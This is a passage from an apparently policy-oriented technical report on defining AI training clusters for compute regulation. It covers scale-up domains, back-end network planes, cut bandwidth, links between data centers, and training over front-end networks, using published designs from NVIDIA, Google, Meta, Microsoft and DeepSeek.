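| NVIDIA NVL576 | 576 | 8 | announced |
| NVIDIA NVL1152 | 1,152 | 8 | announced for the Feynman generation |
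| Google TPU v4 | 4,096 | 64 | in use since 2020 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 160 | chip due in late 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | many | announced in April 2026 |

### Two readings of "machine"

The 2023 US executive order described a cluster as a set of machines connected by data center networking. For a server with eight GPUs, it was easy to say what the machine was. For the systems in the table, the word has at least three possible meanings:

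| If the machine is | Vera Rubin NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 | TPU v4 pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| the scale-up domain | 1 machine | 1 machine | 1 machine |
| the host | 18 machines | 48 machines | 1,024 machines |
| the accelerator | 72 machines | 384 machines | 4,096 machines |

If the whole scale-up domain is one machine, a building full of NVL72 racks is still a cluster, as long as the rule counts the back-end network between the racks. But a TPU 8t superpod would be a single machine with no counted link inside it. Its 9,600 chips can perform 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at four-bit precision, which is above the executive order's cluster threshold of 10<sup>20</sup>. An operator could argue that the order would not apply to a superpod of any speed, because the order covers sets of machines and a superpod would be one machine.

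Matching that speed would take 48 Vera Rubin racks, going by NVIDIA's figure for four-bit training. The links between the racks would count, so the NVIDIA customer would have a cluster of 3,456 GPUs, while the owner of an equally powerful superpod would have no cluster. In practice, a superpod also connects to Virgo and Jupiter, and a rule might cover it because of those links. But an operator with only one superpod wouldn't need Virgo, and the Jupiter connection would bring it under the rule only if front-end links counted.

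If the machine is the host and NVLink counts as data center networking, every NVL72 rack is a cluster of 18 machines. If the machine is instead the accelerator, even an ordinary eight-GPU server is a cluster. Counting a single rack or server as a cluster matters little if duties begin only at a high total, because either is far below any threshold meant for frontier training. It would matter under a rule that put some duty on every cluster, such as registration, because the rule would cover a university department with one rack.

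The problem is worse if a definition leaves both "machine" and "networking" open, because an operator can then choose the most convenient meaning of each. The operator could accept that each host is a machine but argue that NVLink, or Google's equivalent, is an internal bus like PCI Express and therefore not networking. A TPU v4 pod would then count as 1,024 separate machines with four chips each, unless some other network joined them, and the largest scale-up domains would look like the smallest clusters.

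Vendors' descriptions don't settle the question, because they use the language of a single machine for systems of very different sizes. Computer Weekly's *Huawei unveils interconnects to address large scale AI infrastructure bottlenecks* gives Huawei's definition of a SuperPoD as "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines", which applies "machine" to both the whole and its parts. NVIDIA calls the NVL72 rack "one giant GPU", and Jensen Huang, in the company's *GTC 2026 Keynote*, called the 144-GPU system "one giant computer". But NVIDIA also writes that the data center is now the computer, and Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, extend the idea to "campus-as-a-computer".

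### Why the name of the protocol doesn't settle it

A regulator might try to avoid the word "machine" by listing technologies. The list would classify NVLink, Google's inter-chip links and Huawei's UB as scale-up, and InfiniBand and Ethernet as data center networking. This would have worked reasonably well a few years ago, when scale-up networks were proprietary and Ethernet was too slow for scale-up.

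Ethernet is now moving into scale-up networks. The chip company Broadcom has published a framework, Scale-Up Ethernet, which Vallis lists beside NVLink. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops open hardware designs, has a similar effort called Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), which includes both NVIDIA and AMD. UALink, a consortium's open alternative to NVLink, uses Ethernet's electrical signaling with a different protocol on top. Its first specification allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a domain. If a system's scale-up links are Ethernet, a rule that exempted "scale-up links" and counted "Ethernet" would both exempt and count the same links.

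Other companies can also connect their processors to NVLink through a program called NVLink Fusion. Schilling's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* reported in November 2026 that the South Korean companies Rebellions and SK Telecom are attaching their own accelerators this way. Measuring an NVLink domain by counting NVIDIA GPUs would miss these accelerators.

Zuo and colleagues describe an alternative design in which UB, Huawei's scale-up protocol, would also carry traffic between CloudMatrix384 systems, so that one protocol would cover both the scale-up and back-end networks. Huawei chose RoCE for now because existing software works with it. The VPC plane can already carry UB over Ethernet as an option.

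A full NVIDIA Ethernet rack has 256 Rubin GPUs in hosts of eight. Each host is its own NVLink domain, so the rack contains 32 domains, while an NVL72 rack contains one. If each scale-up domain counts as one machine, the Ethernet rack is a cluster of 32 machines and the NVL72 rack is a single machine.

A definition based on function would last longer. It could define a scale-up domain as a group of accelerators that can read and write each other's memory directly, at much higher bandwidth than they have to anything outside the group. The bandwidth condition is necessary because RDMA also gives access to remote memory. This definition works well for current systems, since a Vera Rubin GPU's bandwidth falls by a factor of 7.5 at the edge of the rack.

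The boundary of a scale-up domain may become less clear in future. Vallis describes a compromise for larger systems that connects several domains directly, but with only a third of the bandwidth available within each one. A GPU with 12,000 Gb/s to its own group would then have 4,000 Gb/s to neighboring groups and perhaps 1,600 Gb/s to the rest of the building. Bandwidth would fall by a factor of 3 and then by 2.5, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which drop marked the end of the domain.

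### The domain as the smallest counted unit

A rule that counts accelerators doesn't need to decide whether a scale-up domain is one machine or a cluster. It would define all accelerators in a domain as connected and count them all, so a Vera Rubin rack would add 72 to the total and a TPU 8t superpod would add 9,600. Other links would only determine which domains belong to the same cluster. An isolated superpod would no longer fall outside the rule because it lacks a counted link, and a single rack would be a cluster of 72, which is below most thresholds.

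The best argument for treating a scale-up domain as one unit is that its accelerators are better suited to train together than any others. No sensible rule would treat them as separate, so evidence about the 5,000 cables in a rack's spine would rarely change the result. The verifier also has less work, because the design with 73,728 GPUs has only 1,024 domains to place. The maker wires each rack to a standard design, so the verifier can check the claimed domain size against the product.

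The best argument against it is that domains vary too much in size and can change. A superpod is 2,400 times the size of an NVL4. If a policy limited pods to a few hundred accelerators, a superpod would exceed the limit even with no outside links, and even if its operator had divided it into 150 isolated slices of 64 chips for different customers. Counting each slice separately would be fairer to that operator, but on a pod with optical circuit switches, the count would be valid only until the software next reconfigured the switches.

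This objection justifies an exception for partitioned domains, but not a smaller unit. If the rule started from hosts instead, the scale-up links would join them into the same domain again, unless the operator could prove that those links were off. The safer default is the largest domain that the installed cables and switches can form. An operator who wants a lower count should have to prove that the partition exists and will stay in place. The default can overstate a cluster by at most 71 accelerators per NVL72 rack, but by more than 9,000 for a superpod, so the burden of proof would fall mainly on the few companies that run optical domains of that size.

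## Where does the back-end network end, inside a building and between buildings?

Any rule about training clusters would count the back-end network, because operators build it so that accelerators in different racks can train together. But its edge is hard to find. The maker of a scale-up domain fixes its maximum size, whereas an operator can keep adding switches to a back-end network, and the same Ethernet equipment can now reach another building or state.

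### Leaves, spines and planes

NVIDIA's rail-and-spine layout is a rail-optimized version of the leaf-spine network, in which network cards plug into leaf switches and every leaf switch connects to every spine switch. If each leaf has as much capacity toward the spines as toward the accelerators, the network is non-blocking, meaning all accelerators can send at full speed at once.

The number of ports per switch limits the size of a back-end network. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) explains the arithmetic for the largest training clusters of OpenAI and Microsoft. A current switch has 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. A leaf switch uses 32 of them for accelerators and 32 for spine switches. Each spine switch can connect 64 leaf switches, so two layers connect up to 2,048 accelerators. A third layer raises the limit to 65,536.

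The same switch can instead offer 512 ports of 100 Gb/s. OpenAI and Microsoft split each 800 Gb/s network card into eight such ports and connect each port to a separate leaf-spine network, called a plane. Each leaf connects 256 accelerators and each spine connects 512 leaves, so two layers connect 131,072 accelerators. Alibaba's HPN, a 2024 design, connected about 15,000 in two layers. OpenAI has run pretraining jobs with 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs on multi-plane networks, some of which use four planes of 200 Gb/s.

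Distance inside such a network hardly matters. Araujo and colleagues measured a one-way delay of 5.09 microseconds between GPUs on the same leaf and 6.54 microseconds across the spine. Bandwidth was about 770 Gb/s in both cases. So a regulator would have no technical reason to draw a boundary around each leaf.

Planes make links harder to count. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's version, in which no switch connects one plane to another. The planes meet only at the network cards, each of which has a port in every plane. An inspector who followed the cables of one plane would find every accelerator in the cluster, but only a quarter or an eighth of the cluster's bandwidth. If a threshold just above 100 Gb/s were applied to each port separately, no link in a cluster of 131,072 accelerators would qualify.

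An inspector who traced only switches and cables would mistake DeepSeek's training cluster for eight separate networks, each with an eighth of the GPUs. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), each of a host's eight GPUs has its own network card, and each card belongs to a different plane. Each plane can hold 2,048 GPUs, for a total of 16,384, although DeepSeek installed only a little over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The switches don't connect the planes to each other, so data going from the first GPU in one host to the second GPU in another has to change planes inside a host, for example over NVLink. DeepSeek trained a single model across all eight planes, so a rule has to count accelerators as transitively connected when the chain between them runs through a scale-up link or a host.

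### Oversubscription

Non-blocking networks are expensive, so operators often install less capacity above a certain layer. The oversubscription ratio is the capacity entering a layer from below divided by the capacity leaving it at the top. At 4:1, accelerators that all send upward at once each get a quarter of their nominal speed.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's network for Llama 4, which joins more than 100,000 GPUs in several nearby buildings. One layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. Between zones, the network is oversubscribed by 2.8:1, compared with 7:1 in the network for Llama 3. If each GPU had a 400 Gb/s card, its share of the capacity between zones would have risen from 57 to 143 Gb/s.

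Meta joined the buildings by linking their top layers of switches in a full mesh, with the same 2.8:1 ratio. Compared with communication inside a rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. A GPU therefore has about as much bandwidth to the next building as to the next zone, with twice the delay, which makes the building's wall a poor place for a legal boundary, at least in this network.

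*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a Meta test with 98,000 GPUs in which each copy of the model stayed within one building and only the gradient exchange crossed between buildings. The main problem was hardware failure. With 100,000 GPUs, something failed every 18 minutes and a restart took 10, so the cluster trained for only 44% of the time. The paper's method lets one copy drop out and rejoin later while the others continue, which raised that share to 80%. Because the number of GPUs in such a run changes from hour to hour, the installed links are a much more stable basis for a rule than the number of accelerators working at a given moment.

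### Cut bandwidth

Suppose two halls each contain 9,216 accelerators, with 800 Gb/s of back-end bandwidth per accelerator. The operator could join the halls through a shared spine at full speed, through a shared spine with 2.8:1 oversubscription, or through a few routers with eight 800 Gb/s links between them. A network diagram would show the halls as connected in all three cases.

Cut bandwidth measures how strong the connection is. It is the total capacity, in one direction, of the links between two groups of accelerators. If there are several layers of switches between the groups, the narrowest place counts:

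cut bandwidth(A, B) = the minimum, over all sets S, of the total capacity of the links that lead out of S

S can be any set of accelerators and switches that contains all of group A and none of group B. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this minimum is also the highest rate at which group A could send data to group B with perfect routing.

| How the halls are joined | Cut bandwidth | Per accelerator | Time to exchange 2 TB |
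|---|---|---|---|
| Shared spine, full speed | 7,373 Tb/s | 800 Gb/s | 0.002 s |
| Shared spine, 2.8:1 | 2,633 Tb/s | 286 Gb/s | 0.006 s |
| Eight router links | 6.4 Tb/s | 0.7 Gb/s | 2.5 s |

The last column uses the gradients of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, after they have been summed inside each hall. The eight router links have less than a thousandth of the capacity of the full-speed spine, which makes them far too slow for expert parallelism between the halls. But with data parallelism, they would lengthen a ten-second step by at most 25%, so two halls would still train about 1.6 times as fast as one.

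A non-blocking network has very large cut bandwidth. Google's Virgo fabric connects 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and Siman-Tov and Singh give its bisection bandwidth, the cut bandwidth between two equal halves, as up to 47 Pb/s (petabits per second). That is about 700 Gb/s for each chip in one half if the figure counts one direction, or 350 Gb/s if it counts both.

Splitting a large cluster by unplugging cables would mean removing almost all the links between its halves. A full OpenAI-style network of 131,072 accelerators has a bisection bandwidth of about 52 Pb/s, so removing 90% of those links would still leave 5.2 Pb/s. The operator would have to remove more than 99.8% to get below 100 Tb/s, and two sites connected at that rate still work almost as one cluster. Networks of this kind are also built to keep working when parts of them fail. During OpenAI's 75,000-GPU job, operators had to reboot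 spine switches four times, and in the case that Araujo and colleagues describe in detail, the reboot itself had no visible effect on training speed.

### A published case: Meta's Prometheus

Prometheus is a one-gigawatt cluster that Meta is building across several data-center buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an extra layer of switches above the spines, called backend aggregation (BAG), which connects the back-end networks of different buildings and regions. One diagram shows five buildings under a single BAG layer. Oversubscription between a building's network and the BAG layer is typically about 4.5:1, and the bandwidth between each pair of regions is 16 to 48 Pb/s.

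Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes a non-blocking network for up to 18,432 accelerators, roughly one building. At 800 Gb/s each, the accelerators can send 14.7 Pb/s in total. Dividing this by 4.5 gives a cut bandwidth of about 3.3 Pb/s between the building and everything outside it, or 178 Gb/s per accelerator. That is slightly less than the front-end bandwidth of a Vera Rubin GPU. With 400 Gb/s accelerators, the building's bandwidth figures would all be half as large.

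Five such buildings would have about 16.4 Pb/s toward their BAG layer. Two regions of this size, joined by 16 Pb/s, would have a cut bandwidth of 16 Pb/s. If Meta installed 48 Pb/s between them, the cut bandwidth would rise only to 16.4 Pb/s, because the links between the buildings and the BAG layer would limit it. The real figures probably differ, since Meta adjusts the capacity between regions to demand and available fiber. But under these assumptions, an accelerator would have almost the same bandwidth to another region as to the building next door, so a rule based on a drop in bandwidth could not separate the two regions.

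### Out of the building

Operators extend their back-end networks beyond one site mainly because of electricity. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) points out that moving data over fiber is much easier than moving electrical power. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that clusters with more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions.

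NVIDIA announced its product for this purpose, Spectrum-XGS, in August 2025. According to NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories*, it uses the same switches, network cards and software as NVIDIA's Ethernet inside a data center. It adds algorithms that account for distance. When two devices open a connection, the network detects whether they are in the same data center and adjusts its choice of path and the sending rate accordingly. NVIDIA treats anything over 500 meters as long distance.

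NVIDIA tested the system between sites 10 kilometers apart, using the standard collective operations of its communication library. All-reduce was up to 1.9 times as fast as over ordinary Ethernet, with the largest gains for the large messages typical of training. NVIDIA was comparing its own product with competitors' equipment, and the 1.9 figure is for the best message size. Ten kilometers also adds only 50 microseconds each way, so the result is weak evidence for NVIDIA's claim that data centers can work as one at any distance. But it does suggest that ordinary Ethernet can already perform an all-reduce over 10 kilometers at roughly half the speed of NVIDIA's system or better.

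For a rule on training interconnect, the fact that links within and between data centers share hardware probably matters more than their speed. NVIDIA advertises that customers can shift network capacity between the two uses, so an inventory of switches and cards would not reveal which ones serve inter-site links. Software for training across data centers has also become standard. NVIDIA added this capability to version 25.02 of its NeMo training framework, and *NCCL Deep Dive* explains how NVIDIA's communication library, which most training programs already use, now works across several data centers and adapts to the layout of the network between them.

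Meta has published the most detail about the fiber, in *10x Backbone* (2025). Simple optical modules cover about 3 kilometers, and a stronger type covers 10. For longer links, Meta sends 64 channels of 800 Gb/s, each on its own wavelength, through one pair of fibers, for a total of 51.2 Tb/s per pair. Links over 150 kilometers also need amplifier stations along the way, but Meta's first AI links are short enough to avoid them. The capacity between two AI sites was already twice that of the global network Meta had built over the previous ten years.

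With these optics, 16 to 48 Pb/s would take about 310 to 940 fiber pairs. Meta says it usually has to lay new fiber, and construction on that scale is hard to hide. But a single pair could exchange the trillion-parameter gradients in 0.31 seconds, so a much smaller cable is enough to join two sites for data parallelism.

Smaller companies can also buy such links. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system in which the cloud provider WhiteFiber joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart at 136 Tb/s, with a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. Light in fiber needs 0.83 milliseconds for the round trip, so the equipment adds only about 0.07 milliseconds. DriveNets, which supplied the network, describes the result as "one logical AI cluster" in its case study *Scale-across AI*.

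Microsoft's link is much longer. Its two Fairwater data centers, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Each has a two-layer Ethernet back-end with 800 Gb/s between GPUs and is designed to hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance network, the AI WAN, that joins the sites to each other and to older AI supercomputers. Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of fiber in the US in one year. The company says the AI WAN extends both the scale-up and the scale-out networks of the sites. The scale-up claim is hard to take literally, because light takes at least 5.5 milliseconds to cover the distance, thousands of times longer than a signal takes inside an NVLink rack. Microsoft presents the system as a pool for many kinds of work, including pretraining,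 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, rather than for one giant training run.

| Link | Distance | Delay, one way | Capacity | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, a single fiber pair | under 150 km at first | under 0.75 ms | 51.2 Tb/s | 0.31 s |
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | 0.45 ms | 136 Tb/s | 0.12 s |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin to Atlanta | about 1,100 km | at least 5.5 ms | up to 400 Tb/s | 0.04 s |
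| Meta, one pair of regions | depends on the regions | depends on the regions | 16,000–48,000 Tb/s | 0.001 s or less |

The times assume that the published capacities apply in each direction. For Microsoft, the capacity is the one Lockwood's article gives for the company's network between AI data centers, and the link between these two sites may have less capacity.

Google has the longest public record of training across data centers. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model that year, on TPU v4 pods in several data centers. It used model parallelism within each pod and data parallelism across pods, and its existing networks were fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with several pods of 8,960 newer chips each. In both papers, "multiple datacenters" could mean neighboring buildings or distant ones.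 Google Cloud now offers to connect more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster. A cluster that large would need at least eight full Virgo fabrics.

Pipeline parallelism can also be used to train across data centers. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) demonstrated this with Huawei's Ascend accelerators and an optical network that carries RDMA without losing packets. By overlapping communication with computation, the method reduced the share of time accelerators sat idle by up to 79%. A rule that assumed data parallelism, the usual choice for long links, would miss designs like this one.

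### What distance changes

The added delay has little direct effect on training if data crosses the link only once or twice per step, as in the two-site example. It causes more trouble indirectly, because back-end network protocols depend on fast feedback.

An RDMA sender can have only a limited amount of data in transit before the receiver confirms that earlier data has arrived, and *MatchRDMA* (2026) explains that late confirmations slow the sender down. Keeping an 800 Gb/s connection busy requires about 1.3 MB in transit at any time across OpenAI's spine, and would require at least 1.1 GB between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

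The same delay also slows congestion control. When traffic from several senders meets at one port, the switch stores the excess in its buffer and the senders slow down. Senders inside a building react within microseconds, but over a long link they keep sending at full speed for several milliseconds after congestion starts. In an example from *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026), a switch that must never drop a packet from a 400 Gb/s link with a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds needs about 500 MB of buffer for each queue, to hold everything the sender can transmit during one round trip. That is far more buffer than ordinary data-center switches have.

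In a simulation without such a buffer, two sites with 32 GPUs each were training a mixture-of-experts model. A 250 MB transfer from one site arrived while the GPUs at the other were exchanging 4 GB among themselves, and the switch dropped about 91% of the incoming packets. The sender detected the loss only after a round trip and had to resend most of the data, so the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8.

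Engineers disagree about how to handle congestion over long distances. Meta uses switches with deep buffers for its BAG layer. NVIDIA argues that deep buffers add unpredictable delays, though it also sells the alternative, switches that rely on better congestion control. Scazzariello and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, propose holding the excess packets in spare memory elsewhere at the destination. In their simulations, this shortened a whole training step by up to about 5%. Long-distance congestion thus appears to slow training by a few percent, and these results don't suggest that it prevents training across sites. A regulator could not identify training links by their deep buffers, because telecom companies use the same kind of switch for ordinary traffic and NVIDIA's customers can do without it.

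A limit on the length of a link would exclude very little, because distance does not change how much data the sites must exchange, how much capacity an operator can buy, or the result of synchronous training. The accelerators add up the same gradients as they would in one building. A limit on capacity would exclude more, although training methods that communicate less make it less effective. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that *Decoupled DiLoCo*'s run across four US regions needed 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training.

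### Links that share a fiber

Nearly every large site has fiber to other sites for backups and user traffic. If a rule counted all of that fiber as training interconnect, most of a cloud company's accelerators would belong to one cluster.

It makes more sense to classify each channel by where it ends than to classify the whole fiber. One of Meta's fiber pairs carries 64 separate channels, and an operator could assign 60 to the back-end network and four to backups. A channel extends the back-end network if it connects back-end switches at both sites, so that accelerators' network cards can reach each other over it. It does not extend the back-end network if it ends at routers that only storage servers and users can reach.

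This test works well for Microsoft, which runs the AI WAN over dedicated fiber, as Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* confirms. It is harder to apply to Meta, which builds its AI links alongside its older backbone but also connects the BAG layer to that backbone, so back-end and ordinary traffic could reach the same routers.

The test can give the wrong answer for Google. Koley and Singh say that the Virgo back-end can extend across several data centers, but Siman-Tov and Singh write that Google also uses Jupiter, its front-end network, to join multiple sites for very large training runs. Koley and Singh describe a long-distance network shared by many users, with separate partitions and a guaranteed fair share of capacity for each user. Training traffic can therefore leave a Google site over the same network that serves storage and customers. A rule that counted only links between back-end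 switches could miss the connections that join some of the largest training clusters in the world.

A link's intended use is an equally weak guide. Google sells connections in steps of 3.2 Tb/s so that customers can copy training data to its accelerators quickly. Copying a petabyte takes 0.7 hours at that speed, compared with 22 hours at 100 Gb/s. The same connection would carry the trillion-parameter gradients in five seconds, half the length of a training step. An operator could truthfully describe such a link as a data-transfer service and later use it for training.

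Traffic patterns can help distinguish training from other uses of a link. A backup goes mostly in one direction and can wait until night, while data-parallel training sends equal amounts both ways at every step. Meta encrypts the links between its BAG switches, so an outsider with access to the fiber could not read the data, but could probably still measure its volume and timing. Those measurements would show how the operator had used the link so far, but the link could carry different traffic later.

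A shared link counts toward the cut bandwidth only up to what the accelerators could use if the operator gave them priority. Suppose a 100 Tb/s link normally carries 95 Tb/s of user traffic and 5 Tb/s of gradients. The cut bandwidth between the two sites' accelerators is 5 Tb/s if equipment that the operator cannot reconfigure enforces this split, but 100 Tb/s if the split is only a setting in the operator's routers.

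## Can front-end and storage networks carry training?

Google's use of Jupiter for training across sites shows that training traffic doesn't always stay on a back-end network. It can also leave the back-end network inside a single building, because each host has a front-end connection, which usually carries its storage traffic. On current hardware this connection is four times as fast as the one DeepSeek's hosts used for training a few years ago.

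### What these networks do during a training job

Avesani and colleagues assign dataset loading, checkpoints, logging, monitoring and management to the front-end network. In the NVIDIA A100 GPU clusters described in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), it also carries the scheduling traffic that starts and stops jobs. When a cluster serves users, their requests arrive over the front-end network too. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) also assigns authentication and traffic security to this network.

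Most of this traffic is light. A training step on 16 million tokens, roughly the batch size of Llama 3.1, needs about 64 MB of text for the whole cluster at four bytes per token. Checkpoints are much larger, up to 16 TB for a trillion-parameter model. In NVIDIA's 2026 design for eight-GPU Rubin hosts, the storage systems of all sixteen units together provide 6.4 TB/s. If writes run at half that speed, as in NVIDIA's guidelines for its older B200 systems, saving a 16 TB checkpoint takes five seconds. Saving one every five minutes would occupy the storage system less than 2% of the time.

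The table shows the bandwidth per host in the same design:

| Part of the network | Bandwidth per host, each way | Back-end is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Back-end cards | 6,400 Gb/s | – |
| Front-end card, shared by storage and management | 800 Gb/s | 8 times |
| Front-end above the first layer of switches | 533 Gb/s | 12 times |
| Storage servers | 44 Gb/s | 144 times |

The storage servers limit only traffic to and from storage. Accelerators exchanging gradients over the front-end network would bypass those servers, so the 533 Gb/s figure matters more for training.

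### Is there a physical path?

An accelerator's data can leave its host through any network card, and *R2CC* (2025) describes software that uses this to keep a training job running after a card fails. The other cards read the accelerator's memory directly where the hardware permits. Otherwise, the data passes through the host's main memory. Even a card attached to the host's other processor can sustain more than half its nominal speed. This evidence is indirect because the paper studies card failures rather than front-end cards, but front-end cards attach to the host in much the same way.

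In NVIDIA's design, one Ethernet network outside the host joins all 9,216 GPUs. A cloud customer can't change how software divides up this network, but the operator can, and it is the operator who has to prove the cluster's size.

If the operator removed every back-end link between eight of the sixteen units and the other eight, the front-end network would still provide about 307 Tb/s in each direction between the halves, by NVIDIA's figures. That is three times the capacity at which two sites can train almost as one cluster. With hierarchical reduction, the 2 TB exchange for a trillion-parameter model would take about 0.05 seconds at full speed, adding 0.5% to a ten-second step.

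A front-end network can carry training traffic even if it has its own switches. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a governance paper, describes a front-end with its own switches as part of a typical large data center. NVIDIA keeps its Ethernet network independent of the back-end so that other traffic interferes less with AI jobs. But both networks connect to the same hosts, so a separate front-end is a second complete network between the same accelerators. This makes it harder to isolate two groups of accelerators from each other, because the operator has to cut or limit both networks.

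### Can ordinary software use it?

Training software has long been able to run over ordinary Ethernet. *Holmes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies clusters in which some hosts had InfiniBand cards and others had RoCE cards, two types that cannot communicate with each other. The standard training frameworks of the time therefore sent all traffic between hosts through their Ethernet cards.

NVIDIA's current front-ends also avoid much of the old performance penalty, because their cards support RDMA for storage access. So an operator wouldn't need to write new software or install new cards to train over this network.

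### How much slower is training?

The published measurements compare training over fast RDMA networks with training over slower ones:

| Study | Model and GPUs | Faster network | Slower network | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 3.6 billion parameters, 32 GPUs | 200 Gb/s InfiniBand | 200 Gb/s RoCE | 1.2 times |
| Yang and colleagues | 3.6 billion parameters, 32 GPUs | 200 Gb/s InfiniBand | 25 Gb/s Ethernet | 1.6 times |
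| Park and colleagues | 10 billion parameters, 16 GPUs | 100 Gb/s InfiniBand with RDMA | 100 Gb/s InfiniBand with ordinary internet protocols | 3.4 times |
| Park and colleagues | 10 billion parameters, 16 GPUs | 100 Gb/s InfiniBand with RDMA | 10 Gb/s Ethernet | 5.9 times |

*FCDP* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that RDMA moved 16 GB between two hosts in 0.95 seconds, while ordinary internet protocols took 3.96 seconds at the same nominal speed. A regulator who knew a port's nominal speed but not the protocol could therefore misjudge its real capacity by a factor of four.

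The training method partly explains why the two studies differ so much. Park and colleagues used ZeRO-3, a form of data parallelism that saves memory by spreading the parameters over all the GPUs. It works badly on a slow network because each GPU has to collect every layer's parameters over the network twice per step, in addition to combining the gradients. Two hosts with RDMA processed 14.1 samples per second, or about 7 each, while four hosts on 10 Gb/s Ethernet processed only 4.6 in total. One host alone would probably have trained faster than the four on Ethernet, if the model fit in its memory.

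Park and colleagues propose a different method that can recover some of the loss. Their system keeps a copy of the collected parameters in each host's main memory, so the GPUs don't have to fetch them over the network a second time. This raised throughput by up to 41% when all parameters were being trained.

The type of model matters too. *TACCL* (2021) cites measurements on 100 Gb/s Ethernet in which GPUs sat idle 11% of the time while training BERT, an early language model, and 63% of the time for DeepLight, an advertising model. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real jobs to model how the network affects running time on up to 4,096 GPUs. The running time of xAI's Grok-1 hardly changed over a wide range of bandwidths and delays, while the speed of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model depended mostly on bandwidth. Their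 method gives a lower limit on running time and assumes that the software doesn't adapt its communication to the network.

None of these studies tested a current front-end, whose 800 Gb/s card is 32 times as fast as the Ethernet card in the *Holmes* experiment. But current GPUs also compute much faster and so need more data per second. A simulation by AMD allows a rough estimate of how much a current front-end would slow training. Giving each of 8,000 GPUs three 800 Gb/s back-end cards instead of two shortened the training of a large mixture-of-experts model by up to 13%. If communication time is inversely proportional to bandwidth, communication took about 39% of the training time with two cards per GPU, as in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack. That rack's front-end provides 200 Gb/s per GPU, and at that bandwidth the same job would take about 3.7 times as long as with the two back-end cards.

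Yang and colleagues trained on 32 GPUs over ordinary Ethernet at 62% of the InfiniBand speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls Ethernet with TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, unsuitable for training on more than 16 GPUs. That is reasonable advice for someone designing a cluster, because a slower network leaves expensive accelerators idle, but it isn't a technical limit.

These slowdowns apply when the slower network replaces the back-end completely. An operator who wanted to evade a size limit would keep the back-end inside each group and use the front-end only between groups. Yang and colleagues' system, designed for a similar situation, uses RDMA for data parallelism inside each cluster and ordinary Ethernet for the lighter pipeline traffic between clusters. In most of their tests, it came close to the speed of a single RDMA network. A front-end that is too slow to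 replace the back-end can still connect clusters that each have their own.

### Clusters with only one network

DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 cluster had no separate back-end network. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes 10,000 A100 GPUs in about 1,250 hosts. The eight GPUs in each host shared one 200 Gb/s InfiniBand card, which carried both gradients and storage traffic. That left 25 Gb/s per GPU, an eighth of a Vera Rubin GPU's front-end bandwidth.

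DeepSeek chose this design to save money. The cluster needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a standard NVIDIA design of the same size, and the network cost less than a tenth as much. To make up for the low bandwidth, each host's CPUs first added up the gradients of its eight GPUs, so only the sum had to leave the host. In tests with up to 1,440 GPUs, this method combined gradients at 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s per host, versus 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for NVIDIA's standard library. The bottleneck was inside the host, so even the method's top speed was only about a third of the network card's capacity.

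The cluster trained language models well. When DeepSeek went from 64 to 512 GPUs on a 13-billion-parameter model, the time per step fell from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. That is 6.6 times as fast with eight times as many GPUs, an efficiency of 82%. The paper gives 91%, which doesn't match its step times. Relative to 40 GPUs, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model reached 93% efficiency on 320 GPUs and 76% on 640. These models are small by current standards, and a trillion-parameter model would put a much heavier load on the network.

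*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a smaller example, a job on 16 GPUs that was probably training a model. Its four hosts also had one InfiniBand card each. The GPUs were idle for about one second in every seven, and the pattern repeated for 12 hours. The job therefore seems to have lost no more than about 14% of its time to sharing a card.

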